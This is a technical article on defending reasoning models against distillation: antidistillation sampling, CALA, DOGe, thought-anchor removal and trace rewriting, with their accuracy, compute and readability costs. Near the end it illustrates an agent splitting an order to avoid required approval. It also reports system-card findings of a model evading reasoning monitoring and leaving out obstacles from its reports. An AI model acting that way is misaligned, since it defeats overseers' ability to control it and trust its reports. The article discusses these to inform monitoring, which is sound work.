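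Without knowing which defence the provider uses, the copier could discard the degenerate traces, which would leave about 1,000 of the 2,470. The copier could also ask again. If each response failed independently, 87.5% of problems would have at least one usable response among their four. The real share would probably be lower, because hard problems are likely to fail more often than easy ones.

Hartman and colleagues tested a copier who collects four responses to each problem and keeps one. Of the traces the copier kept from antidistillation sampling, 71.8% had the right answer, up from 36.6% without selection. The table shows how a small Gemma student then did on MATH, and includes the team's own defence, thought-anchor removal.

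| Defence | No selection | Same selection rule for both defences | Rule fitted to the defence, plus clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling | 5.8% | 8.4% | 9.2% |
| Thought-anchor removal | 9.8% | 10.1% | 7.8% |

Selection helped the copier against antidistillation sampling and did little or nothing against thought-anchor removal, which leaves no repeated text to look for.

### A game with a limit on visibility

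Thought-anchor removal comes out of a game in which the provider moves first. In outline, the provider solves

$$\max_{\tilde D\,\in\,\mathcal{B}}\;\min_{A}\;\mathcal{L}\big(A(\tilde D)\big)$$

where $\tilde D$ is the set of edited traces, $A$ is the copier's choice of student and training method, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the resulting student's loss on the task. The provider wants that loss to be high and the copier wants it to be low. The detector enters through $\mathcal{B}$, the set of edits that the provider may make, which excludes edits that would be too easy to spot.

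In their distillation game, Allouah and colleagues also limited how far the defended teacher could move from the original, but they did so to keep the teacher useful. Here the limit also makes edited traces harder to detect. If edited traces had exactly the same distribution as ordinary ones, no statistical test could tell them apart, and the further the two distributions diverge, the more easily the copier can do it. A provider should therefore make a few edits that each do a lot of harm rather than disturb every token slightly.

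### Deleting a few influential sentences

A thought anchor is a sentence in a reasoning trace that strongly influences what the model writes afterwards. The idea comes from earlier research on how models reason. A language model's attention heads determine how much it draws on each earlier token at each position, and some heads concentrate on a few sentences far back in the text. Thought-anchor removal identifies those heads once for each teacher. It then scores every sentence by how much attention it receives from much later ones, and deletes up to $k$ high-scoring sentences that a reader doesn't need.

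Calculations are the most common anchors, but readers need them, so plans and expressions of doubt are easier to remove. For example, an invented trace for the baker's problem might read "I need the total baked before I can take away the sales. 7 × 12 = 84. 84 − 59 = 25." Deleting the first sentence keeps every calculation but removes the student's example of how to decide what to calculate. PART removes self-talk for a similar reason, and TraceGuard, an earlier version of thought-anchor removal, simply looked for sentences beginning with words such as "Wait", "Alright" or "Hmm".

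Like PART's edits, the deletions don't change the final answer. With $k = 10$, the MATH traces lost 22% of their tokens. Deleting random sentences harmed a Llama student much less than deleting anchors did.

The harm to students is still modest. TraceGuard lowered a Llama-3.2-3B student's MATH score from 20.9% to 18.2% when it deleted at most 10 sentences per trace, and to 15.8% when it deleted at most 50, which removed about a third of the text. Thought-anchor removal didn't lower any student's score on MMLU-Pro. It worked better with a larger teacher, Gemma 3 12B, on a harder set of mathematics problems, where a Qwen student lost accuracy and the teacher lost almost none.

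These small effects matter for interpreting the selection test, because Hartman and colleagues give no score in that test for a student trained on undefended traces. TraceGuard had lowered the MATH score of a Gemma student of the same size by only about two points at $k = 10$, so the copier may have had very little to recover. Even after the better of the two selection rules, the student trained on traces from antidistillation sampling scored 9.2%, slightly below the 10.1% of the student trained on traces with thought anchors removed. However, antidistillation sampling had also reduced the teacher's accuracy by about 20 points.

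The deletions are also probably not hard to detect. On MMLU-Pro, a language model that rated traces from 1 to 5 gave the edited traces an average of 3.7 at $k = 10$, compared with 4.4 for undefended traces and at most 1.9 for antidistillation sampling. But the perplexity of the edited traces was 2.2 times the normal level at $k = 10$ and 14 times at $k = 30$, which a copier with some clean text for comparison would notice.

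The paper offers a mathematical guarantee. Suppose that each token depends only on the $m$ tokens before it, and that the model never gives any possible token a probability below $\gamma$. If the defence removes $k$ separate passages, chosen in advance, the divergence between edited and ordinary text of the same length is at most

$$k\,m\,\log\frac{1}{\gamma}$$

The limit doesn't depend on the length of the passages, because only the $m$ tokens after each gap can look out of place. It has an extra term when the choice of passages depends on the text, as it does here. But the divergence for any text of $M$ tokens is already at most $M\log(1/\gamma)$, so the guarantee adds something only if $km$ is smaller than $M$. The edited MATH traces averaged 1,024 tokens, so at $k = 10$ the guarantee adds nothing unless the model uses only about the last 100 tokens of context, and modern language models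 use far more.

A copier who notices gaps might also ask another model to fill them. The selection test didn't cover that kind of repair.

### Restating what the teacher wrote

An obvious way to attack a defence that depends on exact wording is to rephrase the text. Javaheri and colleagues expect most such defences to fail against this, as watermarks in generated text often do. The steering-vector defence in *Antidistillation is Cheap* failed when a capable model rewrote the defended traces.

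Their argument also covers changes beyond wording. A capable model can reconstruct something close to the original trace from any processed version that keeps its meaning, and a provider that removes the meaning also withholds it from customers. The reconstruction doesn't have to be exact, only good enough for the student model to improve by training on it.

Javaheri and colleagues had another language model expand reasoning summaries into approximate full traces. In the test with open models, the teacher was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with reinforcement learning, and the student was Llama-3.2-3B. Immediately after distillation, the student trained on expanded summaries did worse than the one trained on the teacher's full traces. After the students went through reinforcement learning, there was essentially no gap between them, and both did better than a student that had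 skipped distillation.

A repeat of the test used summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For the Claude and GPT models, students trained on expanded summaries again performed similarly to those trained on the full hidden traces, which the researchers had obtained through a weakness they disclosed to the providers. The Gemini test has no such comparison because Google had already closed the weakness.

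The main comparison covers only hard problems, using two benchmarks, Minerva Math and MATH-500. Both draw on the MATH collection, so they are close to being one test. Javaheri and colleagues left out GSM8K, arguing that copiers care about problems their own models can't already solve. However, they report that student models trained on expanded summaries sometimes lost more of their ability in school-level mathematics than those trained on full traces.

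### Training further with reinforcement learning

Javaheri and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning to students trained on traces from antidistillation sampling. They ran the defence at settings that cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% in relative terms, so a teacher that normally scores 90% would fall to 81%, 63% and about 13%. After distillation, a student with 0.5 billion parameters was weaker when trained on defended traces than on clean ones. Reinforcement learning closed this gap at the 10% and 30% settings, but not at the 86% setting.

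The explanation they offer concerns what each kind of training rewards. Distillation minimises the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p_T\,\|\,p_S)$ between the teacher's distribution $p_T$ and the student's $p_S$. This heavily penalises a student that gives a low probability to anything the teacher writes often, so the student spreads its probability widely, and some of it lands on muddled text that the teacher would never write. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, however the student reaches them. With a bonus for variety, it is equivalent to minimising the reversed divergence

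$$\mathrm{KL}(p_S\,\|\,p^*), \qquad p^*(y)\propto e^{\alpha r(y)}$$

where $r(y)$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and $p^*$ is an imaginary perfect teacher that strongly prefers correct responses if $\alpha$ is large. The student can reach a low value by doing one correct thing almost every time.

Suppose the teacher solves the baker's problem by two valid methods, using each half the time, and a small student can learn one of the two patterns below (the numbers are invented).

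| Student | Method A | Method B | Muddled mixture | Divergence from the teacher | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates both methods | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.22 | 80% |
| Settles on one method | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.62 | 99% |

The student in the upper row scores better under distillation, because it resembles the teacher more, while the student in the lower row scores better under reinforcement learning. If defended traces leave a student with habits that often produce wrong answers, reinforcement learning will tend to remove those habits along with the rest of the confusion the traces caused.

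Reinforcement learning doesn't remove every bad habit. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often solves problems by writing a program and then inventing the program's output. Most of its correct answers come from this habit, so reinforcement learning strengthened it. The model averaged 79.3% after reinforcement learning and 84.7% after distillation from a teacher that never wrote programs. A defence might therefore survive reinforcement learning if it planted a habit that limits the student but still leads to correct answers, though nobody seems to have built one.

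The result for antidistillation sampling is less informative than it looks because of the choice of student. In the paper's comparison of training methods, which used undefended traces, the students' average scores across GSM8K, Minerva Math and MATH-500 were as follows.

| Student | Before training | Reinforcement learning alone | Distillation, then reinforcement learning | Added by distillation |
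|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3% | 40.3% | 41.6% | 1.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5% | 64.6% | 65.1% | 0.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 72.6% | 73.1% | 0.5 points |
| Gemma, 2B | 10.6% | 14.7% | 21.5% | 6.8 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2% | 24.3% | 30.5% | 6.2 points |

For a copier who will use reinforcement learning anyway, the fair baseline is the score from reinforcement learning alone. Clean distillation raised the 0.5-billion-parameter student only 1.3 points above that baseline, so a defence that removed the whole gain would lower the score by only 1.3 points, which is easy to miss. The experiment does show that the damage from the defended traces wears off at the milder settings. It is much weaker evidence on whether those traces taught the student anything that lasted, and repeating it with the Llama or Gemma student would be a better test.

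### OpenAI's study of cybersecurity skills

OpenAI examined the same question from the provider's side in a study it described in November 2026. It started every training run from the same pretrained student model. It trained some students only on the summaries and other output that customers see, and others also on the teacher's exact reasoning traces. The tasks were programming and defensive cybersecurity, according to a report on the Spanish news site OKDIARIO, *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

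After fine-tuning, the students with exact traces usually did better on cybersecurity benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, the result depended on the inference budget, the amount of computation a student may use while answering. OKDIARIO reports that the exact-trace student stayed ahead only at the largest budget tested and fell behind at smaller ones. Asianet Newsable describes a slightly broader advantage, which persisted "at higher inference budgets". OpenAI concludes that protecting the traces can limit how far dangerous cyber skills spread.

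In both studies, exact traces gave the student a lead after fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning removed that lead in at least some conditions. Javaheri and colleagues found essentially no gap remaining, while OpenAI still found one at the top of its range.

The inference budget may explain much of this difference. Javaheri and colleagues allowed their students at most 2,048 tokens per answer. They report that the students weren't reaching the limit during reinforcement learning and that raising it made no difference, so these models reasoned briefly. If exact traces mainly teach a student to use long reasoning well, the benefit would appear in a student that reasons at length but not in theirs. The studies also differ in subject, and the mathematics students had expanded summaries, while the accounts of OpenAI's study mention no expansion. Any of these differences could matter, and finding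 out which do would require an experiment that varied them one at a time.

The result at the largest budget probably matters most to a provider, because someone who copies a model for its ability to find software vulnerabilities would let the copy think for as long as it helped. If so, OpenAI's reduction in the success rate of extraction still protects something valuable. At smaller budgets it may protect very little, because training on the summaries works about as well as training on what an attacker would extract.

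### How far these results reach

In their own reinforcement-learning runs, Javaheri and colleagues used students of at most 3 billion parameters because they lacked the computing power for larger ones. A serious copier's student would be far larger. They cite published work in which distillation also gave larger models a better start for reinforcement learning. That work supports their account of how a copier behaves, but it doesn't test a defence. They also avoided the providers' most capable models, partly for safety reasons, and tested only mathematics, where a program can check each answer.

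That last restriction matters because reinforcement learning needs a score. Code can be scored automatically by running tests, much as mathematics can by checking answers, but legal advice and medical explanations can't, so a copier in those fields would need another model to grade the answers. A defence that reinforcement learning erases in mathematics might hold up better in law or medicine.

There also appears to be no comparable test of DOGe, CALA or trace rewriting, and they may not all fail in the same way. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen something the student already does occasionally. If a student solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, eight attempts include at least one success 34% of the time. If it solves the problem in only 0.5% of its attempts, that chance falls to 4%, and training has almost no successes to reinforce. A defence that stopped a student from ever learning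 to solve the hardest problems could therefore keep much of its effect.

A very low score doesn't prove that this has happened, though. Llama-3.2-3B went from 2.2% to 24.3% through reinforcement learning alone, probably in part because it learned to answer in the expected format. The students that the obscure rewriting left at 6 to 14% on GSM8K might recover in the same way. It is still unknown whether they would end above the level that reinforcement learning reaches without distillation, which is what matters to the provider.

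### Looking at groups of queries

Javaheri and colleagues conclude that changing individual responses is unlikely to stop distillation, except in whole subjects that a provider is willing to restrict. For example, Claude Fable 5 refuses cybersecurity questions, and Anthropic reports that this foiled a rival developer's attempt to collect such material. For other subjects, they think providers should look for distillation in batches of related queries while the queries are still arriving.

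The case for judging requests in groups is mainly statistical. As an invented example, suppose a certain wording appears in 5% of a copier's requests and 0.1% of everyone else's, and one request in 1,000 comes from a copier. A single request with that wording has only about a 5% chance of coming from the copier. But if five requests in a group of 100 use it, coincidence is a poor explanation, because 100 unrelated innocent requests would include that many only about once in 14 million times. In practice the contrast would be weaker, because customers who use the same software often send requests built from the same template.

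This kind of detection would also apply to copiers who never train on the teacher's text. Someone who uses a model to grade another model's attempts sends many similar requests, and so does someone running an automated search for prompts that get past a model's safeguards.

Defenders struggle to tell which requests belong together. In a campaign that OpenAI uncovered in July 2026, over 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests with a shared extraction pattern on 24 and 25 July, according to Tom's Hardware. That is about four requests each, too few for any one account to stand out. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI then traced related prompts to a cluster of more than 15,000 users and had shut it down by 28 July. The activity had begun at a low volume on 1 July, more than three weeks before the surge that exposed it.

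Those requests had a recognisable pattern because they asked for hidden reasoning. A copier that needs only ordinary answers can avoid such a pattern. Tom's Hardware also reports Anthropic's allegation that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That averages between five and six requests per account per day, written by people with real questions. To group requests like these, a provider would have to rely mostly on signs outside the text, such as the shared payment methods that Anthropic already looks for.

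## What each defence costs in accuracy and computing

A reasoning model works out its answer from the text of its own trace. If $x$ is the question, $r$ the trace and $a$ an answer, the chance of that answer is

$$P(a\,|\,x) = \sum_r P(r\,|\,x)\,P(a\,|\,x,r)$$

where the sum covers every trace the model might write. DOGe, CALA and the decoding-time defences change $P(r\,|\,x)$, so the model more often has to answer from a trace it would rarely have written otherwise.

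Suppose the teacher solves the baker's problem 98% of the time after a clear trace and 60% of the time after a muddled one (the numbers are invented). If 2% of its traces are muddled, its accuracy is 97.2%. A defence that raises this share to 25% lowers the accuracy to 88.5%, even if it never alters a token of the answer. Switching the defence off when the answer begins would not prevent this loss, because the teacher has already written the trace that the answer depends on.

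The example traces published by Dao and colleagues include a problem in which Charmaine will be 16 in 12 years and the model has to work out her age in four years. The correct answer is 8. Under antidistillation sampling, at a setting where the teacher scored about 65% on GSM8K, the teacher began with stray characters, used 16 as her current age and answered 20. Under CALA, at a similar accuracy, the trace was about 1,000 blank lines and the answer was again 20. A single problem can't show what caused either mistake, but the CALA trace contained no reasoning on which to base an answer.

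Trace rewriting and withholding avoid this loss because the teacher has already answered before the provider edits or hides the trace.

Rewriting can lower accuracy if the rewriter handles the answer as well as the reasoning trace, because it can change the answer. The teacher's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.7 points when Ma and colleagues used a rewriter the same size as the teacher. A provider can prevent this by attaching the teacher's original answer to the edited trace, but the answer will not match the trace if the rewriter has corrected a mistake in the reasoning.

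The loss can also return in a later turn. Suppose the customer asks how many rolls would be left if the baker had sold 70. If the service gives the model the edited trace as the record of its earlier work, the model is again reasoning from altered text. The provider can avoid this by keeping the original trace on its servers or in an encrypted record like the ones OpenAI and Anthropic use. The problem matters most when the model uses tools, because a single task can then take dozens of turns. The rewriting experiments used single questions, so they don't measure this loss.

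### The methods side by side

The table gives changes in teacher accuracy in percentage points, on GSM8K unless otherwise noted. The figures for CALA and antidistillation sampling are averages of three runs at each of four strengths, compared with ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.9.

| Method | What the provider trains | What runs for each answer | Reported change in teacher accuracy | Can the provider switch it off for one customer? |
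|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasty Teacher | A whole image classifier | Nothing extra | −0.5 to −2.6 on three image collections | Only by running a second model |
| DOGe | The LM head | Nothing extra per token | +1.5; MATH +0.8; ARC-Challenge −2.4; CommonsenseQA −0.1 | Yes, by swapping heads |
| CALA | An adapter | The adapter, for every token | +0.1, −6.4, −9.4, −21.1 | Yes, by setting its strength to 0 |
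| Antidistillation sampling | Nothing, but it needs a stored gradient and two proxy copies | Two proxy passes per token | −0.2, −4.9, −10.3, −23.0 | Yes |
| Product-of-Experts | Nothing | One proxy pass per token | −5.6; MATH −1.7 | Yes |
| Rewriting in obscure language | Nothing, but it needs a search for an instruction | A second model, over the whole trace | −0.7 to +2.8, depending on the models | Yes, by sending the original trace |
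| PART | A small rewriter | The rewriter, over the whole trace | None, by design | Yes, by sending the original trace |
| Withholding | Nothing, or a summariser | Nothing, or a short summary | None, by design | Yes, by showing the trace |

These figures are not comparable across rows because they come from different models, tests, sampling temperatures and length limits. Only CALA and antidistillation sampling share a teacher, a set of questions and a baseline, though their temperatures still differ.

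DOGe's effect on the teacher's accuracy varies with the set-up. Four groups have applied it to the same 7-billion-parameter teacher, and their results on GSM8K range from a gain of 1.5 points, reported by Li and colleagues, to losses of about 6 points, in the test by Ma and colleagues and in the weakest usable run by Dao and colleagues. A provider therefore can't rely on published figures and has to measure the loss on its own model.

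A service can limit any language-model defence in the table to some customers, but the computing resources needed to do so vary. With antidistillation sampling, the service can save computation by skipping the proxy passes for trusted customers. DOGe requires a second head in memory, which takes about 1 GB for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

### Speed and memory on one processor

The CALA paper gives the most direct measurement of computing use. Dao and colleagues ran the same teacher in three ways on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor. The teacher answered 64 questions at a time, with at most 1,024 tokens per answer. The last column is calculated from the others.

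| Method | Time per batch | Tokens per second | Average memory | Peak memory | Implied tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended teacher | 25.8 s | 828.5 | 15.26 GB | 20.07 GB | 334 |
| CALA | 31.5 s | 708.3 | 15.88 GB | 20.24 GB | 349 |
| Antidistillation sampling | 89.2 s | 465.1 | 32.39 GB | 39.28 GB | 648 |

CALA takes 22% longer than the undefended teacher and needs hardly any extra memory. Antidistillation sampling takes 3.5 times as long, because each token takes longer to produce and the answers also seem to be about twice as long:

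$$\underbrace{\frac{828.5}{465.1}}_{1.78} \times \underbrace{\frac{648}{334}}_{1.94} \approx 3.46$$

The doubling is an inference, because the paper doesn't report the length of the answers. This inference assumes that the speed counts every token in the batch and nothing else.

In one published trace, antidistillation sampling made the teacher model repeat "Piston" about 300 times in the middle of a correct solution. In another, the teacher worked out the correct price of $15, then repeated some Chinese characters about 900 times before giving the answer. Repeats that come after the calculation leave the answer intact, but the provider still has to generate the extra tokens, and a customer who pays by the token is charged for them.

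With a large teacher, the longer answers would account for even more of the added computation. A small proxy might add only 1% to the computation such a teacher does for each token, but answers 1.94 times as long would still nearly double the total. The provider could stop generation whenever a token starts to repeat, then prompt the teacher for its answer. This would lose little protection, since a copier can delete the repeats with a short script.

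The proxies' parameters take up most of the extra memory. At two bytes per parameter, two copies of a 3-billion-parameter model take about 12 GB of the average 17 GB increase. The rest is probably working data that the proxies store for each conversation. A processor with less free memory can serve fewer customers at once, so the cost per answer may rise by more than the timings show.

DOGe needs no extra computation per token but may make answers longer. Ma and colleagues saw long runs of repeated phrases when they reproduced the method. Neither they nor Li and colleagues report how long the answers were.

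Lower accuracy also increases the processor time needed for each correct answer. The paper doesn't give the defence strengths used in the speed test, so this comparison assumes that the measured speeds apply at the settings where both defended teachers score about 80% on GSM8K. The undefended teacher then needs 0.45 seconds of processor time per correct answer, CALA needs 0.62 seconds (37% more), and antidistillation sampling needs 1.76 seconds (3.9 times as much as no defence).

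### When training in advance pays for itself

A trained defence such as CALA has a larger cost at the start and a smaller one for each answer. It becomes cheaper than a decoding-time defence after

$$N = \frac{C}{s}$$

answers, where $C$ is the one-off cost of training it and $s$ is the saving on each answer.

Suppose an H100 costs $3 an hour, and training and tuning the adapter costs $2,000 (both prices are invented). Per answer, CALA takes 0.90 seconds less than antidistillation sampling, which saves about 0.075 cents. The break-even point is

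$$N = \frac{\$2{,}000}{\$0.00075} \approx 2.7 \text{ million answers}$$

A popular service would pass this within days. A company that offers a specialised model to a few clients might never reach it.

For a model of this size, training is probably a small part of $C$. Dao and colleagues trained on 6,800 examples of at most 600 tokens five times over, for a total of at most about 20 million tokens. The undefended teacher in the speed test would take about seven hours to generate that much text, and a model usually processes existing text much faster than it generates new text.

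Tuning probably takes more computing, because the provider has to generate a set of traces and train a student for each setting it wants to test. At the measured speeds, generating 5,200 traces takes about 43 minutes with CALA and two hours with antidistillation sampling. The decoding-time defence also needs this tuning, so $C$ should include only the computing that the trained defence needs beyond the tuning.

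### Paying again at each release

A provider that uses CALA or DOGe has to retrain the defence for every release and repeat its safety tests with the defence in place. The tests must be repeated because an adapter trained on mathematics problems changes the output for every request, including those the model should refuse, and the experiments on CALA and DOGe measured performance only on exam-style questions.

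If each release needs $2,000 of training and $20,000 of safety tests (also invented figures), the break-even point rises to about 29 million answers per release. With a new release every three months, the service would need roughly 320,000 defended answers a day to break even. But antidistillation sampling also changes what the model writes, so a careful provider would test it too. If both defences need the same tests, the cost of testing cancels out and the break-even point returns to 2.7 million answers.

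A decoding-time defence also takes some work at each release. Antidistillation sampling stores a gradient computed on the proxy, so the provider may be able to reuse that gradient when the teacher changes, but the provider has to find a new value for $\lambda$.

The time needed to add the defence may matter more than the money. Li and colleagues list slower deployment as one of DOGe's limitations. A provider that delays a release by a week to train and tune the defence loses a week of sales of the new model.

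The formula counts only defended answers. If the provider applies the defence to 5% of its traffic, 29 million defended answers correspond to nearly 590 million answers in total. Antidistillation sampling also adds much less computing at that share, raising the service's total processor time by only about 12%. All these comparisons assume that the two defences protect equally well at the chosen settings, but the evidence on CALA and antidistillation sampling does not show whether they do.

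### A second model for every trace

Rewriting moves most of the computation from training to a second model, which has to read each trace and write a new version. Ding and colleagues estimate that PART adds 4% to computation, which matches the ratio of the rewriter's 1.5 billion parameters to the roughly 37 billion that DeepSeek-R1 uses for each token. The estimate seems to leave out reading the original trace, which has about as many tokens as the new version, although a model can read many tokens at once. For a 7-billion-parameter teacher, writing the new version alone would add about 21%.

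Rewriting in obscure language worked best with a capable rewriter. A provider that uses a copy of its best model to edit that model's own traces will at least double the computation for each trace if the edited traces are about as long as the originals. The rewriter in the main experiments, gpt-oss-120b, requires less computation than its size suggests because it uses only about 5 billion of its parameters for each token, but the provider still needs enough memory for all of them.

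Calculating edits from gradients, as Ma and colleagues did, takes far more computation. Even their low-compute version runs a 3-billion-parameter proxy forwards and backwards over the trace ten times, which by a rough count is almost nine times the arithmetic that the 7-billion-parameter teacher needed to generate the trace.

The search for the obscure-language instruction takes about 90 short training runs, a modest amount of computing that is needed only once. Ma and colleagues then used the method with teachers of 7 and 120 billion parameters, so a provider may be able to reuse the instruction across releases. The provider would still have to check that the instruction works on the new model's traces.

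### The delay before the reader sees anything

Most chat services stream their output, showing each word as soon as the model writes it. CALA, DOGe and the decoding-time defences allow this because they change a token before the service sends it, but a rewriter can't start until it has some text to edit.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the teacher generates 60 tokens a second, the trace is 3,000 tokens long, and the rewriter produces 200 tokens a second. If the rewriter starts only when the trace is complete, the customer sees nothing for 50 seconds, and the last edited words arrive 15 seconds later.

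PART edits the trace in segments, which could shorten the wait. If each segment is 300 tokens long, the teacher finishes the first in 5 seconds and the rewriter edits each one in 1.5 seconds, so the rewriter keeps up and finishes 1.5 seconds after the teacher. This works only if the rewriter is faster than the teacher. Shorter segments reduce the delay further, but they limit how far PART can move a conclusion ahead of its reasoning, because it edits each segment separately. Neither Ding and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues report the delay in practice.

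A provider that leaves the answer unchanged can send it as soon as the teacher has written it, and send the edited trace afterwards. In a chat application, the provider could also edit a trace only when somebody opens it. If customers open one trace in ten, the cost of rewriting falls by 90%. But a copier would open every trace, so the provider would save nothing on the copier's requests.

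## Whether the reasoning stays useful to legitimate users

How much a defence reduces a trace's usefulness depends on what the reader wants it for. People use traces in at least four ways, listed in the table. The last two mostly concern agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps, often with nobody checking each step.

| Use | What the trace must offer | What the user can do without |
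|---|---|---|
| Checking an answer | Readable steps with no gaps between the question and the answer | A record of how the model really got there |
| Learning a method | Readable and complete steps that are also correct, since a learner may not notice a false one | A record of how the model really got there |
| Finding the fault in an automated task | A true record, mistakes included | Correct steps and good prose |
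| Watching an agent for unwanted actions | A true record of what the agent intends, early enough to stop it | Tidy or complete working |

For checking an answer, a worked solution is equally good whether the teacher followed it or a second model wrote it afterwards. But a developer looking for a fault needs to see the original mistake, such as an agent reading 7 trays as 17 and ordering too much flour. Ma and colleagues believe that their rewriter corrected some of its teacher's mistakes. Such a correction would give a learner a better lesson, but it would hide the mistake from the developer.

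### How readable the defended traces are

Dao and colleagues reproduce a GSM8K trace in which a teacher defended by antidistillation sampling answers an English question partly in another language, with malformed fragments in between. They call it "anti-distillation hacking" when a teacher keeps its score by getting the final answer right but its reasoning becomes incoherent.

An automatic judge scored fluency from 1 to 100. The table gives average scores over three GSM8K runs for antidistillation sampling and for CALA, the trained add-on. The undefended teacher's traces scored 97.3.

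| Setting | CALA: teacher accuracy / fluency | Antidistillation sampling: teacher accuracy / fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 89.4% / 97.5 | 89.2% / 96.4 |
| Second | 83.0% / 94.1 | 84.5% / 88.5 |
| Third | 79.9% / 87.5 | 79.1% / 64.5 |
| Strongest | 68.2% / 79.3 | 66.3% / 36.6 |

At the weakest setting, both defences leave the text about as readable as before. At the third setting, their readability scores differ by 23 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance because the standard deviations are 7 to 9 points. At the strongest settings, CALA scored 77 on MMLU and antidistillation sampling scored 43.

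On MATH, when both teachers were about 58% accurate, CALA scored 93 and antidistillation sampling scored 86. At the strongest settings, antidistillation sampling scored higher, 85 to 74, but CALA had cut the teacher's accuracy to 46%, compared with 60% under antidistillation sampling.

CALA's lead may again come partly from its lower sampling temperature, since its weakest setting scored 2 to 3 points higher for fluency than the undefended teacher on MATH and MMLU.

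Average scores also don't show how the damage is spread across traces. An average of 64.5 could come from a set in which 42% of traces are wrecked and score 20 while the rest are intact and score 97 (invented figures). It could also come from traces that are all slightly irritating to read. A customer checking an answer could put up with slightly irritating traces, but would often have to ask again if 42% were wrecked.

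### Whether the steps are correct and complete

Dao and colleagues manually audited one trace from each defence for each of 50 GSM8K problems. Both teachers were about 79% accurate. A trace was "strictly valid" if it passed all three checks.

| Check | CALA | Antidistillation sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Every substantive step is correct | 36 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| The answer follows from the reasoning shown | 45 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
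| The trace shows enough to verify the answer | 47 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Strictly valid | 36 of 50 | 31 of 50 |

The difference of five traces isn't statistically significant. Both traces were valid on 25 problems, neither was on 8, and only one was on the other 17. CALA's was the valid one on 11 of those 17. If the two methods were equally good, each of the 17 would be a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur 33% of the time. If the true rates are 72% and 62%, an audit would need about 265 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

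The first and last rows of the table match, so every trace with correct steps also passed the other two checks. A careful reader checking for wrong steps would therefore have caught every invalid trace in the sample. A learner is worse off, because 28% of CALA's traces and 38% of those from antidistillation sampling contained a wrong step. The audit didn't include the undefended teacher, which gets about one GSM8K answer in ten wrong, so it can't show how many of these errors the defences caused.

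Traces in these tests were often complete even when they were hard to read. In the single runs at about 79% accuracy, antidistillation sampling scored only 70 for fluency, but 45 of its 50 audited traces showed enough to verify the answer. A patient reader can usually recover the argument from the surrounding nonsense, and so can someone copying the model who uses a script to clean up the traces.

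### What PART's readers were asked

Ding and colleagues tested PART on human readers. PART removes self-talk from reasoning traces and puts conclusions before their supporting steps. The researchers sampled 50 original traces and prepared two other versions of each, one edited by PART and one summarised. Each participant saw four pairs, two pairing PART's version with the original and two pairing it with the summary. For each pair, they chose the more informative version or called a tie.

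The 31 completed questionnaires gave 124 comparisons, 62 of each kind. Most participants judged PART's versions about as informative as the originals and clearly preferred them to the summaries. This is a point in PART's favour for a provider that now shows only summaries.

However, the study asked participants only which text seemed more informative, which is easier than verifying an answer or finding a mistake. With 62 comparisons, a result near 50% also has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. A test closer to real use would be to plant an error in half the traces and measure how often readers found it in each version.

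Ding and colleagues also compared the texts automatically, using a model that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For 90.1% of the originals, the closest match was their own PART version, and for 7.3% it was their own summary. The average similarity to the original was 0.950 for PART and 0.889 for summaries, where 1 is the maximum. Summaries score this high despite leaving out most of the working, so the measure seems to reflect mainly the subject, and changing "84" to "74" would probably barely affect the score.

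PART instructs its editing model to rewrite self-talk as plain statements and avoid the first person. This can make a guess read as a fact. In an invented example, "Hmm, I'm assuming the 59 includes returned rolls" might become "The 59 includes returned rolls." The edit removes the doubt, which was probably the most useful part of the trace for someone checking the answer.

### The text the model reasoned from

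With DOGe, CALA or a decoding-time defence, the customer sees the text that the model used to reach its answer, even if it looks odd. If the trace contains "Roughly 60 sold", the model did continue from 60. If a defence rewrites the trace instead, the customer sees text that the model didn't use to reach its answer, which may leave out steps the model took or include some it didn't.

Suppose a bakery's agent needs a manager's approval for any order above 500 dollars. It writes in its reasoning: "The flour costs 600 dollars, which needs approval. Two orders of 300 avoid that." A rewriter asked for concise, impersonal prose might produce "The flour costs 600 dollars. Two orders of 300 cover it." Both sentences are true and easy to read, but they no longer show that the agent is splitting the order to avoid approval. Antidistillation sampling might have left stray characters in the original,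 but the manager would probably still have seen the plan.

PART also reorders every trace so that the model appears to have settled on a conclusion first and then argued for it. An auditor may want to know whether the model did that or worked its way to the conclusion, and the reordered trace no longer shows which.

A modified model's trace accurately records which words came before the answer, but it doesn't show why the model chose them. A developer who finds "Roughly 60" in the trace can't tell whether the defence made the model estimate or it would have done so anyway. They might spend a day changing their prompts to fix a fault that the provider introduced. Running the task many times with the defence on and off would help, if the provider allowed it.

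### Unaltered traces can also mislead

Dao and colleagues caution that their audit doesn't establish whether a trace is faithful to the teacher's internal computation. The same is true of a teacher without any defence, because a model's trace can omit steps it computed internally or include a justification that played no part in its decision.

The AI newsletter thezvi quotes at length from OpenAI's recent system card for GPT-6.2, the safety report that accompanied the release. According to the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests, and both GPT-6.2 models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. The second finding is about reports rather than reasoning traces, and neither finding measures how often ordinary traces mislead customers. The findings matter most to people monitoring agents,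 because monitoring through the trace depends on the model writing down its intentions.

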